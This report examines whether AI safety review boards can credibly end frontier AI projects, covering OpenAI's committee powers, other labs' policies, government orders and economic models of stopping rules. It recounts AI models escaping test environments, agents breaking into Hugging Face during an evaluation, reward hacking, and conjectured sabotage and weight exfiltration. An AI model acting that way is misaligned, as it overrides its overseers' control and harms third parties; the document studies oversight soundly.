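# Whether an AI safety review board can end a project for good, and how such decisions are made under uncertainty

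## The decision a review board faces after a safety incident

An AI safety review board judges whether an AI project is safe enough to continue. Some boards are committees of a company's directors, some are groups of its own staff, and some are outside the company. Most of the time, a board reads plans and test results. It has a harder job after a safety incident, when a model still in development has done something unsafe, such as getting out of the closed computing environment where engineers were testing it. The board must then decide what happens to the project.

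After a safety incident, a review board can let the project continue unchanged because the incident was trivial or the existing safeguards dealt with it. It can have the developer redesign the project, keeping the goal but changing the system, its training or its safeguards. Or it can terminate the project, with no plan to resume.

On the first day nobody knows why the model behaved as it did, so the board usually suspends, or pauses, the project. Work stops, but the developer keeps the team, the equipment and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and could restart quickly. Suspension often leads to redesign. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew its employees' access to a long-running model that had evaded its restrictions, trained the model further, added monitoring and then restored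 limited access. If nobody sets a date or a condition for ending a suspension, outsiders cannot tell it from a termination.

Of the board's options, termination is the one that may not last, even if the board has every right to order it. Continuing imposes no immediate burden on the developer, and a redesign takes money and months but still leaves the company with a project. Termination takes away a project on which the company has already spent heavily, perhaps while rivals carry on with the same kind of work.

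### How developers make a frontier model, and why harm can come before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Developers first pretrain it on a very large dataset, which gives the model its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes pretraining as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training strengthens behaviour that scored well. The score only approximates what the developer wants, so a model can learn to earn high scores without achieving the intended result. Researchers call this reward hacking, and OpenAI warns in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it becomes more dangerous as models gain abilities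 such as carrying out cyberattacks.

Testers measure what the model can do and how it behaves, both during and after training. Employees use it for practical work, and finally the company releases it to customers. A training run is one continuous process of adjusting the weights, and producing a model usually takes several runs.

Release is the last of these steps, and a model may be in use long before then. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "deployment" to cover both releasing a system to certain users and applying it to certain real-world tasks. By that definition, a model that a company's own engineers use every day is already deployed, even if customers don't know it exists. The paper takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so someone must still decide what risk is acceptable.

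Most of the harm a text-only model can do requires a person to act on what it writes. A model that can run code and use software tools can do harm directly. In *Path to Astra* (2026), its account of the safeguards for Astra, a model with advanced hacking abilities, OpenAI distinguishes the risk that malicious people use the model for attacks from the risk that the model itself takes unauthorised actions. Malicious people can't use the model before release unless they steal it or have help from an insider. But the model can take unauthorised actions whenever it runs with tools. Reinforcement learning and evaluation consist largely of running it with tools, so training and testing can themselves cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

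*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that tests a developer runs just before release do nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. Its examples of such misbehaviour, which include sabotaging AI research, copying the model's own weights off company hardware and winning over human supporters, were conjectures about what capable agents might do. The Hugging Face break-in is enough to support the narrower claim about timing without them.

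OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company says it will require stronger safeguards or stop. At the "High" threshold, OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys the model. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the company's work into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation during the research stage, before any frontier RL run continues.

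This changes what a review board has to judge. A board that could only rule on releases would have had nothing to decide before the Hugging Face break-in, because nobody was seeking approval for a release.

### What a board can end

"Project" is a loose word, and a board can end things of very different sizes.

| What the board ends | What stops | What can still go on |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | One process of adjusting a model's weights | Saved copies of the model, other runs, a fresh start with new settings |
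| A model | All training and use of one set of weights | A successor built from the same data and methods |
| A planned release | The launch to customers | Internal use, further training, a later launch |
| A product | Customers' access to a service | The model behind the service, and other products that use it |
| A line of research | All work towards a kind of system or ability | Other research at the company, and the same research elsewhere |

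The table's rows run roughly from small to large, but a larger one does not always include the smaller ones. For example, a company can cancel a release and still use the model internally every day. A single research job is smaller than anything in the table. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes OpenAI's Control Room, a system that can record a job as terminated and cut off the model's output to it within 35 seconds, without affecting the model, its weights or its release date.

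Suppose a company is training a model named Heron to do long software jobs for business customers. During a reinforcement learning run, Heron gets past the network restrictions and takes passwords from another firm's server. The review board orders a stop, and the company announces, "We shut Heron down."

The announcement is true of the training run, which stopped that evening, but not of the model. A copy of the weights from the night before is in storage, and engineers could start a new run from it within hours. If the board orders them to delete every copy, the announcement becomes true of the model too, but the product that Heron was meant to power still goes on sale on schedule with an older model. Meanwhile, the research group keeps its training tasks and scoring software and begins work on a successor named Egret. If the scoring gave full marks for any finished job, however the model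 finished it, then Heron learned that taking passwords was rewarded. Deleting Heron would leave that cause of the incident in place, and Egret would probably learn the same thing.

A board can also cancel too little to remove the danger. If the board had cancelled only the public release, engineers could have kept using Heron with the same tools and network access. Customers had no part in the incident, so keeping Heron from them would not prevent another one.

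UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. The company had also delayed the full internal use of a frontier model and suspended the general release of new ones. These are three separate holds, and lifting one does not lift the others. UA.News adds that smaller-scale internal research continued throughout.

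Even a single decision can be hard to classify as a termination or a suspension. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which sounds like the termination of a planned release. Seven weeks later, OpenAI cited the same model as an example of holding back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, which sounds like a suspension. To avoid this ambiguity, a board has to specify the level at which its order applies and what happens to saved weights, internal use and successor models.

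### The two errors, and who pays for them

A board can err by ending a project that the developer could have made safe, or by letting a project continue that nobody could have made safe. Ordering a redesign does not avoid this problem. If no redesign can fix the fault, a board that keeps ordering redesigns is still letting an unsafe project continue, though more slowly.

A mistaken termination would hurt the developer first, and the effects of temporary suspensions give some idea of how much. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards after the Hugging Face incident brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that the hold on some of OpenAI's work could put the company on a different release timeline from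 Anthropic's while both were preparing to sell shares to the public. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as calling his company's six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

A critical blog post, *Same Song, New Ticker*, questions how much that delay cost. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the news made headlines, but the company was also joining a major stock index that day, so the rise proves little. The post also notes that Anthropic's prospectus had warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. These are all losses from suspension, and a suspended project may still produce a model to sell. Termination forfeits the income the project would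 have earned as well as the time.

When a board ends a project that could have been safe, people outside the company lose something too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues against stopping AI development because it would forgo large benefits, in medicine and other fields, and because authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. This argument is much weaker against ending one project among many, because a rival or a successor can often supply something similar.

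Wrongly letting a project continue harms people outside the developer more than wrongly ending it does. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its evaluation. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues more generally that developers who build models in secret put the public at risk without its knowledge or consent. Courts can make the developer pay for some of the damage. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has yet tested these allegations. Even a successful suit comes after the damage, and no payment could make up for harm on the scale that most worries safety researchers.

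Wrongly continuing a project is also easier to detect than wrongly ending one, because a second, worse incident may expose the mistake. Wrongful termination leaves almost no evidence, because nobody finds out whether a redesign would have worked. For the same reason, a board that was right to end a project must justify a definite loss without being able to point to the disaster it prevented.

### What "credibly" means

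A board can credibly terminate a project if people inside and outside the company expect it to do so when the facts meet its criteria, and expect everyone concerned to obey. The insiders are employees, executives and investors, and the outsiders include rivals, regulators and anyone who would suffer if the project went wrong.

"Its own criteria" means conditions that the board or the developer set beforehand. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, finds that the published developer policies it covers state conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards are insufficient. However, a halt may be only a suspension. If a board's criteria only call for halts, nobody can predict when it would end a project for good.

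A board's power to end a project is credible only if people expect the directors to order a termination and the staff to carry it out. Either expectation can fail on its own. Directors may be willing to terminate a project while managers quietly move the work to another team, or staff may be willing to obey an order that everyone knows the directors will never give. A board that has never terminated a project may still be credible if no project has met its criteria for termination, so the number of terminations is a poor measure of credibility.

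Executives' expectations about the board matter well before any incident. If they believe the board will enforce its criteria, they have reason to fund the safeguards early and to avoid promising customers a launch date. If they expect the board to give way, they will sign contracts and announce a date, and each such commitment makes it harder for the board to enforce its criteria later.

Amodei's essay contains a promise that can be tested against the definition. He believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He may well mean it, but the criterion is a belief held by the company's own leaders, and outsiders cannot observe when they change their minds. *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the same objection to Anthropic's six-week delay, which lasts until the company is satisfied by its own standard. Because a false statement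 in a prospectus carries legal risk, the post does accept that some delay took place.

Companies can also change their criteria before anyone has to act on them. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but softened that language in February 2026. An outsider who knows this will give less weight to the next promise. However, Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. If so, that is evidence that the company is willing to bear the cost of delaying a model. It is weaker evidence that the company would end a project for good, because it can still expect to earn money from a delayed model.

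## Who can order an AI project ended, and whether the order holds

A board can end an AI project only if it has the authority to order this and the people running the project obey. The authority comes from a charter, a contract or a law, which anyone can check if the document is public. Whether people will obey is harder to check, because few boards have given an order that cost their company much. There is evidence on both at OpenAI, where two state attorneys general obtained written commitments about the safety committee in 2025 and the committee's chair testified in 2026 about how it had used its powers.

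### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior people from across the company, reviews test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision. The Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, oversees these decisions.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the advisory group no way to block leadership's decisions. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. It can accept a risk that the group considers too high, and it can decide without the group's participation, because the group does not have the ability to "filibuster". The group must also try to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. Ending a project is one of the most disruptive measures, so members who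 wanted it would first have to show that no milder measure would work.

Under the same framework, the board of directors may reverse leadership's decision or "mandate a revised course of action", a phrase broad enough to cover ending a project. The full board holds this power, while the committee reviews decisions and asks for reports. The framework also predates OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, which left it with two boards. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of OpenAI's critics, pointed out in September 2026 that OpenAI had still not updated the text, so an outsider cannot tell from the framework which board may overrule the chief executive.

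### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI's restructuring turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and left the original nonprofit in control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to object in return for commitments, which the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists.

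Paragraph 8 requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. Directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests, so a director may not vote to keep a dangerous project to protect the share price. But paragraph 8 would permit a director to vote to keep it out of a sincere belief that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals.

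Paragraph 9 makes the Safety and Security Committee part of the nonprofit and lets it oversee safety practices in developing and deploying models. It also provides for a separate contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. Paragraph 10 keeps the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, off the company's board but lets him attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive. Under paragraph 11, the committee may require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Paragraph 14 requires that, within a year, at least one director besides the chair serve only on the nonprofit's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review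 of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly identical conditions and calls the committee "a critical decision maker" on safety.

None of these paragraphs mentions ending a training programme, deleting a model's weights or closing a line of research. The most severe measure in paragraph 11 is halting a release. If the committee ordered something more drastic, the company's lawyers could argue that the words "up to and including" limit its power to halting releases and less severe measures.

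The committee could reasonably reply that paragraph 9 covers development as well as deployment. If a new training run is an action relating to safety, the committee could refuse to approve it, and enough refusals would end a project in practice. But the committee can only refuse what the company asks to do. Copies of the weights would stay in storage, because keeping them there requires no approval, and a later committee could approve what this one refused.

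The separate contract may resolve this, but OpenAI has not published it. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has also not explained publicly what it counts as a "safety and security" issue. The group wants OpenAI to disclose the contract's wording and the September 2024 board resolution that first set out the committee's authority.

The nonprofit can also end a project indirectly. Its board appoints and can remove the company's directors, so it could replace them with directors willing to give the order. In practice, most members of the nonprofit's board also sit on the company's board, so they would have to remove themselves.

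OpenAI cannot drop these commitments on its own, because the memorandum lasts until both parties agree in writing to end it. A San Francisco court hears disputes about it. The protection for the committee's powers is less clear. Paragraph 11 says that the committee will keep its authority, but then requires only advance notice to the attorney general of any "material changes" to it. If OpenAI narrowed that authority after giving notice, the attorney general might have to go to court to find out whether that was a breach.

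### How other developers divide the power

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework are published policies on dangerous capabilities that describe who decides what. The table uses the 2025 versions. Developers revise these documents often, and Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026.

| Developer | Who makes the decision | Who could overrule it | Strongest measure described |
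|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Safety and Security Committee; board of directors | Halting a release; halting development until adequate safeguards exist |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board of directors, with a majority chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Deleting the weights of a model that the company cannot secure |
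| Google DeepMind | Internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council | Management and board of its parent company, Alphabet | Withholding general release until a council accepts the safety case |
| Meta | Senior managers, after review by internal and outside experts | Board of directors, under a controlling shareholder | Stopping development of a model at the highest risk level |

Unusually, Anthropic's 2025 policy named an irreversible step, though only for a model that the company could not protect from theft even with interim measures. The decision was up to insiders, since the Responsible Scaling Officer is a company employee and the first two people in the post were both co-founders.

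Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has some independence from the business because its trustees hold no shares in the company. They have the right to choose a majority of its directors, but they can't stop a training run themselves, so they would have to pick directors who would. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change this arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trustees might therefore keep their power in an ordinary disagreement but lose it if nearly every investor opposed them, as could easily happen after an order to end the company's most valuable project.

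Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and holds a majority of its shareholder votes. A safety panel there could persuade him to end a project, but no internal body could keep it closed against his wishes.

### What outsiders can order

A government doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill, but its powers may cover only part of what the developer does. Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses. These powers became enforceable in August 2026. They apply to models on the European market, and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission could therefore have a model withdrawn from the European market, but it would struggle to stop a developer from training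 one in California.

In the United States, the federal government has intervened in AI projects without a law written for that purpose. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that the White House opposed, on security grounds, Anthropic's plan to expand access to its Mythos model from about 50 companies to about 120. According to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the government then ordered Anthropic to shut down Mythos and another model, Fable 5, in June 2026, citing national security. The article does not name the order's legal basis, so it's hard to predict when the government would issue another or whether a developer could successfully challenge one.

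Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. According to TechRepublic, the bill would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their most advanced models and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to slow or shut down a model after a serious incident, such as a loss of control or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. It would initially apply to companies earning at least $500 million from the technology and to models that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. In mid-November, Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* still described federal legislators as debating AI regulation, so the power remained a proposal. Even if the bill passed, a shutdown would be an emergency measure, and ending a project for good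 would require a further order barring the developer from restarting the model or building a replacement.

A court can also give orders, and California asked for several when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of creating a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that endangers or obstructs the public. He wants a judge to make OpenAI obey the law, develop and test its models safely, and pay for its violations. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that he also wants it to give up profits from the practices he calls risky. In the terms used here, he is asking for a compulsory redesign. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties,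 and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants both the company and the nonprofit whose committee is supposed to restrain it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and other developers signed, is voluntary. ITPro reports that OpenAI links its new programme of outside assessments to the accord's commitment to independent checks on safety controls. An assessor under the programme can report that a control has failed, but agreeing to an assessment does not commit a developer to ending a project.

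Outsiders also need information before they can use any powers they have. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. If the allegation is true, even a state that can compel evidence has struggled to learn what happened inside the company.

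### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior in a firm may have the right to reject any of a subordinate's proposals and still approve almost all of them, because the subordinate knows more about the options.

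Their model has a superior and a subordinate choosing among several projects, some of them very bad. Each can put effort into investigating the projects, and may or may not learn what they would bring. Let *E* be the probability that the superior finds out and *e* the probability that the subordinate does. An informed superior chooses for herself. If only the subordinate is informed, she accepts his recommendation, since his choice is likely to be better than a guess. The subordinate therefore effectively decides with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

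Suppose a safety committee has a 10% chance of learning on its own what an incident means, while the managers who run the project have a 90% chance. The committee then makes its own informed choice in 10% of cases. In 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9), it adopts the managers' view, even though it always has the right to decide. In the remaining 9%, neither group understands what happened. In Aghion and Tirole's model, no project goes ahead when both are uninformed, but an AI project that is already running continues unless someone stops it.

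The model also shows how much a superior should investigate. If *B* is what she gains from the right choice, and α is the probability that the subordinate's preferred project also suits her, the marginal benefit to her of investigating is *B*(1 − α*e*). When their interests coincide and he is well informed (α and *e* are both close to 1), checking his work gains her very little. After a serious incident, managers may want to save a project that the committee ought to end, which lowers α and makes independent investigation much more valuable.

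An incident also makes investigation harder. Aghion and Tirole found that subordinates gain real authority when their superior is overloaded or the decision is urgent, and a part-time committee is likely to face both problems in the week after a break-in. More checking by the committee can also weaken engineers' motivation to look for faults, which an AI company needs them to keep doing, because subordinates who expect their superior to overrule them have less reason to investigate for themselves. A committee can reduce this problem by rewarding people who report bad news, even when it rejects their recommendations.

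### What OpenAI's committee has to work with

Much of what the Safety and Security Committee learns comes from the company it oversees. Paragraph 10 entitles the chair to the information that the company's directors receive, but the directors depend on managers to notice a problem and pass it on. *Not For Private Gain* says it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the containment failures that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. The committee's right to safety information would have been of little use if staff had not recognised those failures as important. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in roughly two years, including the one responsible for preparedness. Employees may have continued the work elsewhere in the company, but the committee lost groups whose main job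 was to look for the problems it needs to hear about.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro reports that assessors can use some of the same internal material as OpenAI's researchers, including saved versions of models, source code and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these assessments could raise *E*, but only if the findings reach the committee directly and early enough to affect its decisions. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes sense for fixing faults but is less useful for deciding whether to close a project.

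The committee's members have their own ties. Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026, and *OpenAI Report Card* counts him and Kolter as the only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors who do not also sit on the company's board. That meets the requirement in paragraph 14. The other nine have duties to both organisations. Not For Private Gain adds that two directors appointed in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. Ending a major project could therefore affect a supplier to their own businesses, though this doesn't prove that either would vote badly on a safety question.

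Christiano's appointment adds expertise to the committee. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training language models, and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems in line with human interests. He is also unlikely to play down the danger. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. But TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) reports that he is only an observer on the company's board, so he has no vote there. He also wrote that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and his appointment does not yet count as a result.

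Not For Private Gain's most practical complaint is about staff. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone specifically to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If the committee wanted to test management's claim that a model could be fixed, it might have to rely on the same people who made the claim.

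Paragraph 13 of the memorandum requires the company to provide the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides if the two disagree. The committee could use this provision to ask for a permanent technical staff, but the nonprofit may not have used it. If the committee still has no such staff, the nonprofit's own directors, most of whom also sit on the company's board, are partly responsible.

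The public also learns little about what the committee does. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, noted that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents when Christiano joined. OpenAI's first annual report on its mission, due around the end of October 2026, could show how often the committee has intervened, but it had not appeared when Not For Private Gain published its review in September. The memorandum makes OpenAI responsible for writing the report and requires it to demonstrate progress towards the mission. It doesn't require the report to list the committee's decisions, so OpenAI could meet the deadline without disclosing them.

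### Boards whose decisions met resistance

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their greatest formal power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main commercial partner, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

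The directors had the right to remove Altman. WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated the episode for OpenAI, later concluded that they had acted within their discretion, though Altman's conduct had not required his removal. According to Piedmont Exedra, David Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofit governance, testified at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the organisation's mission. The directors failed because nearly everyone needed to run OpenAI could go elsewhere. Aghion and Tirole's model does not cover this, because the subordinate in it influences the decision through what he knows and cannot undo it afterwards.

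The episode is imperfect evidence about ending a project. WilmerHale found that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal. The directors explained their decision poorly, and many employees were loyal to Altman and expected to sell shares soon. Staff might respond differently if a board closed one project after an incident they had all read about. Even so, a board that orders engineers to delete a model they spent a year building also depends on their cooperation, and a rival might be glad to hire them.

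Kolter testified at the same trial in May 2026 that the Safety and Security Committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model, that its questions had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. This sworn testimony that OpenAI deferred to its committee more than once counts against the view that the committee exists only on paper. Not For Private Gain accepts that the testimony is encouraging.

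The lack of pushback against delays is weaker evidence about termination. A sensible executive might accept a short delay without complaint to keep good relations with the committee. Kolter's account, as the group quotes it, also leaves out which models were delayed, for how long and at what cost. If OpenAI had been about to miss a launch date it had promised investors, the lack of pushback would be much stronger evidence. As the committee's chair, Kolter also has some reason to present it as effective. The jury sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports, but it was not deciding how strong the committee was, and Musk said he would appeal.

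TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* covered other trial testimony from Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, about a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft reportedly deployed in India before the Deployment Safety Board, an earlier review body, had assessed it. Campbell did not think the model was very dangerous, but she objected because OpenAI needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". The case also shows that a board's order must reach the partners who hold a copy of the model.

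The claim about a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, is more doubtful. Musk's lawyer claimed that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Piedmont Exedra reports that Schizer called such conduct unacceptable, but his answer assumed that the lawyer could prove the facts. If the claim is true, managers can avoid a board's formal authority by deciding that a case falls outside it.

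The longest record comes from outside the frontier AI companies. Axon, an American maker of Tasers and police body cameras, created an ethics board of outside experts in 2018 to advise it on AI. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, because the technology was not accurate enough and did not work equally well for everyone. Axon agreed not to sell it at that time. The company gave up fairly little by agreeing, since it had no such product on the market.

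In 2022, Axon's ethics board voted 8 to 4 against a limited trial of police drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. Nine members of the board resigned in protest, and Axon then paused the project. The resignations led to a suspension when the vote had not, probably because they were public and embarrassing. But the members could not resign again if the project resumed, and by leaving they gave up their say in any later decision about the drones.

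Axon also returned to face recognition. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compared people's faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Axon described the test as early research, not a product launch. The ethics board had advised waiting until the technology improved, so the company could argue that it was respecting the advice. But the experts who gave that advice were no longer there to judge whether the technology had improved enough. The advisory board's "no" lasted about six years, until Axon decided for itself that the board's condition was close enough to being met.

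### A checklist for judging a board's power

A board whose authority came from legislation would avoid some weaknesses of company boards. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines the US government taking over the development of artificial general intelligence and proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts binding power to approve or reject new training runs. That situation may never arise, and Congress could later change the law. Several features of the proposal would still be useful in a private company, and they appear below with the questions that the cases above raise.

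1. Where does the board's power come from, and can outsiders read the document? Managers can rewrite a company policy quickly. A charter, a contract with a regulator or a statute is harder to change.
2. What is the largest thing the board can end? Look for explicit words about training runs, stored weights, internal use and successor models.
3. Can it act without waiting for a request? A board with only an approval right cannot easily order the deletion of a model that nobody is asking to use.
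4. Who tells the board about an incident, and how soon? Hastings-Woodhouse recommends an emergency channel modelled on one that US intelligence agencies created in 1959, which cut the time that critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one in its first year. She also wants technical staff to have a formal way to dissent, with a representative who can protect their anonymity and a process that must resolve the complaint.
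5. Who appoints, reappoints and removes the members? Check what they own, which companies they run and whether they also serve on the board of the business they are judging.
6. Does it have its own technical staff? They should be able to inspect the model and repeat management's tests without permission from the project's managers.
7. Who would carry out the order? A board needs to know which employees and partners hold copies of the model, and what it would do if they refused or resigned together.
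8. May the board, or a member who disagrees with it, publish a decision without the company's consent?
9. If managers ignore the order, who can take them to court? A regulator with a right to sue is more useful than a public promise that nobody can enforce.
10. Has the board ever refused something expensive? Find out what the refusal cost, whether managers tried to get round it, and whether it was still in force several years later.

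## Stopping rules written before an incident

A board with the authority to end a project can either wait for an incident and judge it on the facts, or adopt a stopping rule, a condition set in advance under which work must stop. Waiting lets the board decide with much more information, but it may also give managers less reason to prevent the incident.

### Why a board would bind itself

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem, now called time inconsistency, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan is time-inconsistent if a later step is no longer the best choice by the time it is due, even though nothing unexpected has happened and nobody's aims have changed.

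One of their examples is a flood plain where the government doesn't want houses built. It can announce that it will never build dams there, and if people believe this, they will live elsewhere. But once there are houses on the plain, protecting them is worth the cost, so the government will build the dams. People who foresee this ignore the announcement and build houses there.

The same thing can happen with Heron, the imaginary model that took another firm's passwords. Suppose finishing Heron is worth $30 million to its developer. An escape during training does $40 million of damage to other firms, and continuing after an escape causes a further $20 million of damage on average. The managers can spend $4 million on better containment, which cuts the chance of an escape from 50% to 10%. The managers count only the developer's gains and losses, while the board counts everyone's.

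If the board decides after an escape, the first $40 million is lost whatever it does. Continuing brings in $30 million and risks $20 million, so the board lets Heron continue. The managers expect this and don't buy the containment, since an escape will cost them nothing. The project is then equally likely to gain $30 million or to lose $30 million once the damage to other firms is included.

Now suppose the board has committed to ending Heron after any escape. Without containment, the managers can expect $15 million, half of Heron's value. With containment, they can expect 90% of Heron's value minus the $4 million cost of containment, or $23 million, so they buy it.

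| | Board decides after an escape | Board must end Heron after an escape |
|---|---|---|
| Do the managers buy containment? | No | Yes |
| Chance of an escape | 50% | 10% |
| Expected value to everyone, before work starts | $0 | $19 million |

Judged in advance, the rule is clearly better. But Heron will still escape one time in ten, and ending it then loses a net $10 million. Someone on the board will point this out. If the managers expect the other members to be persuaded, they won't buy the containment, and the rule will have had no effect.

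The example depends on the managers being able to prevent escapes. If the chance of an escape were 50% whatever they did, the rule would only destroy value, and the board would do better to decide after an escape happened. Stopping rules are therefore most useful for incidents that a developer can prevent with effort and money.

### How a clinical trial decides when to stop

Medicine has the most developed practice of deciding beforehand when to stop. In a typical large drug trial, researchers assign patients at random to the drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor their doctors know who is taking which. A data monitoring committee compares the two groups during the trial. Its members are usually doctors who specialise in the disease and at least one statistician, sometimes joined by an ethicist. They should have no part in running the trial and no financial stake in its result.

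The US Food and Drug Administration's 2006 guidance on these committees recommends that the drug's sponsor, usually the company that makes it, not see the interim comparison. A separate statistician prepares it for the committee alone. If the sponsor or the doctors knew which group was doing better, they might change which patients they recruited or how they treated them, and the trial would no longer be a fair test.

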